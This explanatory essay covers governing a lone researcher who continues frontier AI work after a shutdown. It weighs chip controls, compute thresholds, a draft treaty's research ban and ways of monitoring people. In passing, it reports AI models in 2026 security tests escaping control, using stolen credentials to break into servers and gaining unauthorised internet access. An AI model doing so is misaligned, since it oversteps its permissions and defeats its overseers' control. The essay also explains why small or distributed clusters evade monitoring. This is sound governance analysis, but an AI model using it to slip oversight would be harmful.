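# Governing the lone researcher who continues dangerous AI work after a shutdown

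## What continuing AI work after a shutdown would involve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI research aims to make the next ones more capable. A shutdown is an order to stop a line of that research, and may come from an employer, an ethics board, a regulator, a law or a treaty. AI companies stopped parts of their own frontier research several times in 2026, and politicians and researchers have proposed much longer and broader stops.

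A lone researcher is one person, perhaps with a few helpers, who works without any institution's approval or knowledge. The case that matters for governance is someone who has the skill to advance frontier AI, knows about the shutdown order, and continues in private. For example, an engineer might spend years working on training methods at a large AI company before the company or a new law ends the project. The engineer thinks critics exaggerated the danger and keeps testing ideas at home on a few rented chips.

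Four other cases resemble that of the lone researcher but call for different remedies. A company that defies a regulator has premises, staff and bank accounts, so the regulator knows whom to fine. A state's secret project has public money and professional security behind it, which makes it a matter for diplomats and intelligence agencies. A criminal who misuses a released model may do great harm, but does it with abilities the model already has. When an AI system escapes control, there may be no disobedient person. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had escaped control and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

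Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, sorts potential violators of a research ban into secret state projects, established organisations, and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers". Scher expects the last group to make progress, "if at all", either slowly and with many contributors or through a wholly new approach. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose director argues against making AI models any smarter. An advocate of a halt has reason to hope that lone researchers cannot undo it, so Scher's judgement needs support from measurements of what a small amount of computing power can do.

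The need for human experts may be temporary. Most AI research now requires both experts and computing power, but Scher expects AI systems to take over a large share of the research, perhaps all of it. Once AI systems can do the experts' part, a person of ordinary skill with enough computing power could fill the lone researcher's role.

### What the researcher would need

Compute is the computing power that people use to train, test or run AI models. It is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At full speed, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one with fifteen zeros) in the number format common in AI training. Eight of them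 would perform 10²¹ operations in about a day and a half, or in several days at the efficiency real training reaches.

Much useful research fits within that limit. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. An average consumer owns less hardware than that, but Scher knows of no detection method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The figure covers only the compute used to develop a method, which is far less than the compute needed to train a frontier model with it. Many ideas that do well in small experiments also work less well in large ones, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only at scale. Someone who wants to know whether an idea advances the frontier therefore needs more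 chips, and a larger cluster is easier to detect.

Algorithmic progress means developing training methods that reach the same capability with less compute. It is the contribution a lone researcher could most plausibly make, since a method can start as an idea and a short piece of code. It also weakens any rule based on the size of a training run, such as a training threshold, which is the number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it or stop it. If a new method halves the compute that a given model requires, a run that used to exceed the threshold may fall below it.

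Open weights let the researcher start from a trained model and skip the most expensive stage of the work. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model. A later shutdown does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

A researcher who leaves a company cannot take its data centres, and would have to steal a large file to take its unpublished weights. Knowledge is easier to take, and Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

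### Who can order a stop

By December 2026 AI companies had issued several stop orders to their own staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first paused all runs of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

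Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

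OpenAI stopped again in September, after another research model gained limited internet access. This suspension covered training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses are a poor test of whether researchers obey an order to stop. They lasted weeks, covered only part of the work, and were presented by the companies as temporary, so a researcher who disagreed only had to wait for them to end. An employer's authority also extends only to its own staff, machines and unpublished models. Someone who resigns no longer has to follow the order, although contracts and trade-secret law still apply.

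Ethics boards and regulators can stop work at institutions they do not run. In the United States, institutional review boards examine research on human subjects before it begins, and Scher lists them as a precedent for reviewing AI research plans in advance. One example of a regulator's order is the export control directive that Anthropic received from the US government on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but complied by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s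 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The June directive concerned access to finished models, and research only indirectly, but it shows why an order to a company is comparatively easy to enforce. Although Anthropic disagreed publicly, it had customers, lawyers and a service it could shut off. A person working at home on a downloaded model has none of these, and the government may not know where to send an order.

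A shutdown could take the form of a national statute, which would bind everyone in the country, or a treaty, which would require states to forbid the research at home. Both have been proposed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports the US ban on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty. Restricted research is research that such a law or agreement would forbid or place under supervision. Where its boundaries should lie is an open question, and a researcher working near them could continue, sincerely believing that the rule does not apply.

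### The chance that somebody continues

A shutdown can fail because of the one person in the field most willing to continue, and other researchers' support for a slower pace is little evidence of what that person would do. Many people in the field do want a slower pace. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). People like these seem unlikely to continue the work in secret.

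Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this difficulty in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of agents, any one of whom can undertake an initiative that affects all the others. Even when every agent cares only about the common good, the initiative will go ahead more often than is optimal if each acts on personal judgement.

People make errors when they judge uncertain matters. Suppose that continuing a line of AI research would do somewhat more harm than good, and that a hundred well-meaning researchers each estimate the balance. Most of them get it right, but a few are too optimistic and conclude that they should continue. The harm occurs if even one of them does. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone on their own judgement in such situations.

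If n people could each act alone, and each does so with probability p, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and a p of 0.1%, that chance is about 63%, whether their motives are good or bad.

The value of n depends on whom one counts. Scher gives a range from thousands, for technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable overall. The table shows how the chance of at least one continuation changes for two group sizes.

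| Probability that each person continues | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance at 5% among 10,000 people, p would have to fall to about one in 195,000.

All of this assumes that people decide independently of one another. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI systems, discusses the same formula, with n as the number of AI subsystems that might each cause a disaster. It rejects the formula as naive, partly because developers who see one failed attempt will tighten their control over all similar systems. Similarly, catching one researcher could lead the authorities to search harder and could deter others. The risk is then closer to the chance that somebody succeeds before the authorities catch anybody. This helps only if the authorities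 notice failed attempts, and a failed experiment in a spare room attracts no attention.

Researchers also read the same arguments and hear of the same arrests, so they will tend to make similar decisions. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 decide alike, the chance that anyone continues drops from 63% to 0.1%, but if one continues, all of them do. Differences between people raise the chance instead. Suppose one person in the 1,000 has a 50% chance of continuing and the other 999 have a 0.05% chance each. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one continues rises to about 70%.

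The formula probably needs its largest correction because it counts everyone who starts, including those who fail. If only one in a hundred ever achieved anything dangerous, the 63% would become a 1% chance of a dangerous result.

Deterrence lowers the probability that a person who could continue the research will do so. Its effect depends on both the chance that the authorities find out and the penalty. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort were proportional to the number of researchers, the low end would leave 200 of 20,000 still working.

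Detection means that someone who can intervene learns of the work early enough that stopping it still helps. It limits how far a person who starts the work can get, and the prospect of being caught deters others. Verification is a broader term for the methods an authority uses to gain justified confidence that people are following the rules.

### Evidence from other fields

The AI pauses of 2026 were too short and too partial for anyone to estimate p from them, or to learn how a person who continued would be discovered. Other sciences have had rules for decades, and some scientists have secretly broken them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from gene-edited embryos, and investigators later asked which colleagues had known. Cases of hidden biological laboratories and unapproved trials show how concealed work is discovered. Research misconduct, such as inventing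 data, is common enough that there is a long record of penalties and of what offenders did afterwards. In all three kinds of case, trained people with careers to lose knowingly broke the rules.

The comparison is weak in several places, and most of the differences would make a lone AI researcher harder to find than the people in the records. Biological work needs samples, equipment and often patients, and a patient can talk or fall ill. Scher notes that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A biologist also usually needs helpers, who could become witnesses, whereas an AI researcher can hand much of the work to AI systems. Scientists who invent data generally do it to publish, which puts the evidence in front of readers. Some AI researchers might publish too, out of conviction, but others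 could stay silent for years. The records also include only people who were caught, so they probably overstate how often concealment fails.

There are four competing views on what to do about such a person. One is to control the chips, on the reasoning that frontier work takes more compute than anyone can hide. Another is to ban the research and monitor the people able to do it, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute they need. A third is to rely on the profession, whose members are the most likely to notice a colleague's private project and to talk the colleague out of it. The fourth is to prepare society for the results, on the assumption that somebody will continue whatever the rules. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether one person with a few chips can advance the frontier or only repeat what others have done, and whether anyone close to that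 person would know and report it. They also disagree about whether the threat of prison deters someone who feels sure of being right, and how long everyone else would have to prepare if a lone researcher did succeed.

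## The case for controlling chips instead of people

Supporters of chip controls argue that training a frontier model takes a data centre, which a private person does not have. If so, a government could enforce a shutdown by supervising the sites large enough for the work, and leave individuals alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) was the first full statement of this approach. The paper focuses on companies and states more than lone researchers, but its reasoning also applies to them because it depends on the difference between industrial quantities of computing power and the amounts one person can get.

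### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the chips.

Large clusters are detectable because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a large grid connection. In 2023, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts.

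Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must either own it or rent it from the owner, who can cut off access at any time. Two people also cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

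Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed, and calculate the largest training run a cluster could finish in a given time. The supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared. A rule that applies to a handful of companies can therefore cover nearly every advanced chip before it is sold.

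Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. Algorithms rate low on detectability and excludability. Skilled people do somewhat better, rating medium on everything except quantifiability, where they rate low because no measure shows how much a given person could contribute. Sastry and colleagues also object to controlling people on principle, because they think personal freedoms, including privacy and freedom of thought and association, rightly limit how governments can control researchers.

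For governing the lone researcher, the main attraction of chip controls is that an authority regulating data centres does not have to know what anyone reads, thinks or writes at home. The first safeguard that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exempt small-scale AI computing.

That exemption is safe only if small-scale computing cannot produce the most dangerous models. The evidence for this in 2024 was that training runs were growing quickly and new capabilities tended to appear first in the models that used the most compute. The compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that controls on compute work less well once a model's weights are public. Their argument is therefore weaker for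 a researcher who starts from open weights.

### What sixteen chips can do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let private owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which makes that limit useful for testing the claim about individuals.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit number format, which is twice its speed in the more common 16-bit format. The treaty's authors assume that training keeps the chips busy half the time, and call this realistic but optimistic. The speed of the whole set is then:

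16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that speed, the 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, 10²⁴ FLOP in two years and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 200 years. The draft treaty would require developers to get approval for any run above 10²² FLOP and would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take 16 H100s six years. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same chips ten years. Both models were somewhat behind the frontier in 2025, when the largest training runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP by outside estimates. The 20,000-chip cluster mentioned above could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months. If training compute has kept growing at its earlier pace, 16 H100s would fall even further short of what is needed to train the models of late 2026.

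So the central claim holds for training a frontier model from scratch with known methods, but it is much weaker for altering an existing model. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate it, and 16 H100s, which the chip limit allows, would reach that in 73 days. The calculation also covers only the compute for a training run, and finding a better method can take far less compute.

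### How the controls work, and what exists now

A chip registry would record who holds each chip from the factory onwards. Under the draft treaty, authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare these with what owners declare. Governments would give 14 days' notice before chips moved. Firmware that reports a chip's location could help, but according to the treaty proposal, existing chips lacked it in 2025 and owners could refuse the update.

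The current US system, export licensing, gives officials information about chips bound for certain foreign buyers. Even so, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, according to the treaty proposal. A sale from one American to another is not an export, so the licensing system does not record it.

Cluster reporting puts the duty to report on the cluster's owner. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, far more than any hobbyist would have had. The draft treaty would set a much lower threshold. Governments would keep a register of every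 cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days.

Identifying cloud customers matters more for a lone researcher, who is more likely to rent chips than to buy them. Banks already have to identify their customers, and "know your customer" rules would require companies that rent out computing power to do the same. Most AI developers rent, and outside China most of the data centres that can train large models belong to a few providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Heim points out that a provider does not normally see what its customers compute, but does know how many chips they use and for how many hours. The provider can use this to estimate the size of a training run, and can end the rental if something looks wrong.

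The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a form of chip control in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would check that notification before supplying the chips. At first the requirement would apply only to large training runs, to spare smaller users the burden.

American identification rules have been aimed at foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 required identification only of foreign users of cloud computing. Another rule applies to sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The government has reviewed these sales case by case since 15 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an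 exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and must list intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

Remote-access licences are the newest of these controls. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, took the position that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in a third country.

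Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

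"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Sixteen H100s are about 2% of it.

None of these American measures would reveal a private individual renting chips. An American who rents 16 H100s from an American provider is not a company headquartered in China and uses a small fraction of the regulated amount. The provider would have payment details and a record of use, which could help an investigator who already had a suspect. But the rules described here don't require the provider to ask what the customer is doing or to alert anyone.

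A government could lower the reporting thresholds after a shutdown and extend them to its own citizens. Providers would then report many students, scientists and small companies who rent similar amounts of computing power for permitted work. The number of chips and hours would not distinguish them from someone continuing banned research. An authority would need either some information about the computation itself, which raises the privacy problem that chip controls are meant to avoid, or another reason to suspect a particular customer.

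### Why small clusters are hard to find

The draft treaty sets a timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring after it takes effect. The table below compares this timetable with the time each size of cluster would need for two training runs. The figures for 10²⁶ FLOP extend the authors' calculation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Target for registering the cluster |
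| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 3,200 years | Never |

The dates are goals in a plan that no government has tried. Even if authorities met those dates, they would not register clusters of 100 and 16 chips until about the time a prohibited run could finish.

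Smaller clusters are harder to detect because the best methods depend on size. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs power lines and substations that show up on satellite images, and it gives off a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 chips is still probably easy to find. The treaty proposal describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips, where satellite images help less and investigators would rely more on sales records, inspections and interviews with technicians. It predicts that the search will become quite difficult below 100 chips. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the plan makes more use of black market monitoring and sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. It lists no useful method for finding a single chip.

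Small clusters of chips are hard to detect by their electricity use. Based on figures from Sastry and colleagues, a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 16 chips draw about 20. That is roughly as much as two or three electric cars charging at home, and no satellite would detect it. Training on hardware spread across many places would be even harder to detect, since no single site would stand out.

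The limit of 16 is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what authorities could enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed the limit, and hardly anyone would do so by accident. A prohibited run from scratch takes two years with that many chips, which the authors consider impractical. A lower limit would catch more hobbyists and be even harder to enforce than 16, which they already expect to be a challenge. They say the limit might still have to drop to eight.

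The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, also uses eight chips as its example. Nine chips would cost at least $270,000. The site argues that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a cluster can safely be, because a limit set too low hampers a few people's projects, whereas one set too high could end in human extinction. Neither number comes from a measurement of what is safe. Both proposals would allow a lone researcher to own a cluster larger than most people could afford.

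### How long the controls would last

All the times in the table assume that training methods stay the same, but methods are improving. According to an estimate cited in the draft treaty paper, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so a capability that takes C FLOP today would take C / 3ᵗ after t years. If that trend continues, a model that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁴ in a little over four years. After almost five years, 16 H100s could train it in one year instead of 200.

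The compute requirement may also fall in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Hardware is also getting cheaper, which adds to the problem, at least where the law doesn't limit a person's computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two to two and a half years.

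Heim accepts that controls on compute will not work forever, and says that using them "buys us a couple of more years". In a 2023 interview with Heim, Rob Wiblin worried that a home computer might be able to train a dangerous model, perhaps within a decade or two. Heim answered that the largest developers would have much better models by then. Those developers would encounter new dangers first, and governments could use the stronger models to defend against people with weaker ones. Heim also expected that most people would not want to use their models to do harm.

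This reply works best while the leading companies keep advancing. After a shutdown they stop, and anyone who continues in private is catching up with a fixed target. But a shutdown should also slow the fall in compute requirements, because the companies that stop have the most researchers and the most chips for experiments. The whole industry's threefold yearly improvement is a poor forecast of what a few people would manage in secret. How much the trend would slow is unknown, and how long chip controls would stay effective depends on it.

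*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, presents a later version of the case. Trager, Brundage and Egan had also worked on the 2024 paper. Harack and colleagues still regard compute as easier to control than data or algorithms, and expect that to remain true however AI methods change. But they plan for rapid algorithmic progress and for training spread over many sites, and conclude that small data centres would need supervision as well as large ones. They think governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Some proposed schemes would build verification into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on this, with views ranging from "feasible within two years" to "impossible".

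A small data centre is still much easier to find than a few machines in a private home. If better methods made those few machines enough for dangerous AI work, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers or give up on controlling chips. The draft treaty combines its chip limit with a ban on research that makes small clusters more capable, because its drafters doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

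## The case for banning the research and monitoring researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit, but does not expect that limit to hold if researchers keep finding better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore also bans the research itself, although MIRI admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

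The drafters worry about the steady fall in compute requirements and sudden jumps like the transformer, and also about approaches to AI other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Research on these other approaches might involve only a few people and commonly available hardware, so chip controls would do little to stop it.

The steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability may be faster than the drafters assumed. Their figure, a factor of three a year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending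 on the averaging method. The paper forecasts a fall by a factor of about 20 in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which 16 H100s would need 200 years to train.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the model takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 6.6 years | 7.6 years |
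| 3× | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

These times again assume that the whole industry keeps working. The rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A shutdown would slow the fall, but only if researchers stopped. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

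### What the draft treaty would forbid

Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, or for getting around the treaty's compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

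A lone researcher could realistically attempt only the first two. The second is on the list because many small clusters can add up to a large one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes simulations in which distributed training passes 10²⁶ FLOP with under $4 billion of hardware, split into clusters too small to trigger monitoring. Only a state or a large company could pay for that hardware, but one person could write the software for distributed training.

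Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. States could allow controlled research if they monitored it and let the division review it. They could not carry out prohibited research and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The division could move the boundary as the technology changed, and researchers could ask it for a ruling.

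States would also have to refrain from helping prohibited research through funding, hosting, teaching or publishing. This duty was meant for work split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If national laws extended the duty to private parties, it would apply to those a lone researcher relies on, such as the provider that rents out the chips or the website that hosts the code.

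The treaty would bind states, so punishing a person would require national law. Under Article IX, each state would appoint a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary of the banned research and explain where that boundary lies. The agency would also impose penalties heavy enough to deter people but proportionate to the offence, and states would pass any laws it needed to do so. The drafters propose no particular sentence, but they expect that penalties may have to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that states could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

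People may also make a forbidden discovery by accident. Someone developing a medical model might find a training trick that makes general-purpose models much cheaper, and would normally publish it or tell colleagues. Under Article IX, the agency would run a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries and share the reports with the Research Controls division. The drafters suggest the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data as a template. However, Article IX does not promise immunity to people who report discoveries, so a nervous researcher might keep quiet.

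For cross-border checks, Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. The interviewee's home state could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. The division could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Employment tracking is suited to following engineers who leave a company when its project ends. A former frontier researcher who had no job for a year would stand out, but one who took an ordinary programming job and ran experiments in the evenings would not. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate, which Barnett sees as a weakness of any system built on tracking and interviews.

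### How many people the authorities would have to watch

The draft treaty says this monitoring may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. That estimate starts from the 2,708 contributors credited on six models, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, and nearly doubles the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail. The treaty suggests that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the work. A wider circle of about 70,000 people attends top AI conferences.

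These figures are rough. Scher (2025) put the technical staff of top companies at only 1,000 or 2,000 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from three months before the draft. Contributor lists also leave out anyone who has never worked at such a company, and a new approach to AI could come from outside these companies.

Having few top researchers to monitor helps most in detecting secret state projects. Barnett notes that a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed because there are so few. A lone researcher recruits nobody, so the only sign is a change in that person's habits.

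The list of experts to watch would lose much of its value once AI systems could do the experts' work, because it would miss a newcomer who directs such systems. That may happen soon. According to the think tank IFP, one of the claims behind a July 2026 letter from over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies is that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. Scher expects weaker legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but the systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

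### Paying researchers to do other work

The draft treaty would put many researchers out of work, and it is meant to reward compliance as well as punish violations. The main precedent cited for the rewards is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. The centre gave Soviet nuclear researchers paid work on peaceful projects and kept them in contact with scientists abroad, so that they would have less reason to work on other countries' weapons programmes. Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, is also cited as evidence that a state can control experts by paying them well.

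A similar centre for AI could offer former frontier researchers jobs in medicine, materials science or AI safety. It would probably work best on people who mainly want a salary and interesting problems. An engineer who thinks critics exaggerated the danger has a different motive, and could take the job and continue the banned research at home. Skilled programmers can usually find other work, so money may matter less to them than it did to nuclear scientists after the Soviet collapse.

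The choice of job matters too. Researchers would find work close to their old research most attractive, but it would keep their skills current and might give them access to chips. Scher counts researchers as high-risk partly because their permitted work resembles the banned work. Still, a job gives a researcher colleagues, who might notice if something were wrong. The drafters do not say how many Soviet scientists the centre kept out of weapons work, so its value as a precedent is hard to judge.

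### Which checks could reach a person at home

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions, which go well beyond the treaty's provisions. Scher had "rogue academics" partly in mind but grouped the mechanisms by other criteria. The table instead sorts them by whether they could reach someone with no employer and no declared chips.

| Could it reach this person? | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
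| Yes | Whistleblowers; intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets; intelligence gathering to find unknown ones; interviews; lie detection; search warrants and inspections; sting operations |
| Only if the person uses monitored chips or lets others test a model | Reviewing training runs for new methods; reviewing training data; monitoring the content of AI use; monitoring chips for experiments; restricting chips to approved models; testing models for unexplained gains |
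| Only by changing what the person knows, wants or can obtain | Warnings from political leaders; outreach to researchers; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping algorithms and data secret |
| No | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; signed attestations by staff; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping; controlled workplaces; monitoring chip design tools; monitoring chip factories |

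The ten mechanisms in the last row depend on an organisation or researcher who has declared themselves to the authorities, or on a company that makes chips or design software. For example, an auditor needs an office to work in, and an attestation needs several employees to sign it. Scher would also apply some of these checks to individuals, but somebody working in secret has no reason to register.

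Tips are the most promising of the seven that could work. Scher models the rewards for them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. That formula works when the offender is a rich company, but a percentage of what a court could collect from one person might be very little, so an informant's reward would have to come from public money.

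Open-source monitoring means searching what people publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does when it reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scher thinks some people who defy a ban might post their findings for ideological reasons or organise events, which would make them easy to find. To try to find those who publish nothing, intelligence agencies could look for payments for rented chips.

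Interviews would start from a list of known experts. Scher suggests adding lie detection, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test could flag far more innocent people than offenders. If 70 of the 70,000 conference attendees were breaking the ban, a test that caught 80% of offenders and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 56 offenders and about 3,500 innocent people. Scher answers that even a weak signal can justify a closer look, but each closer look takes investigators' time and intrudes on someone who has probably done nothing wrong.

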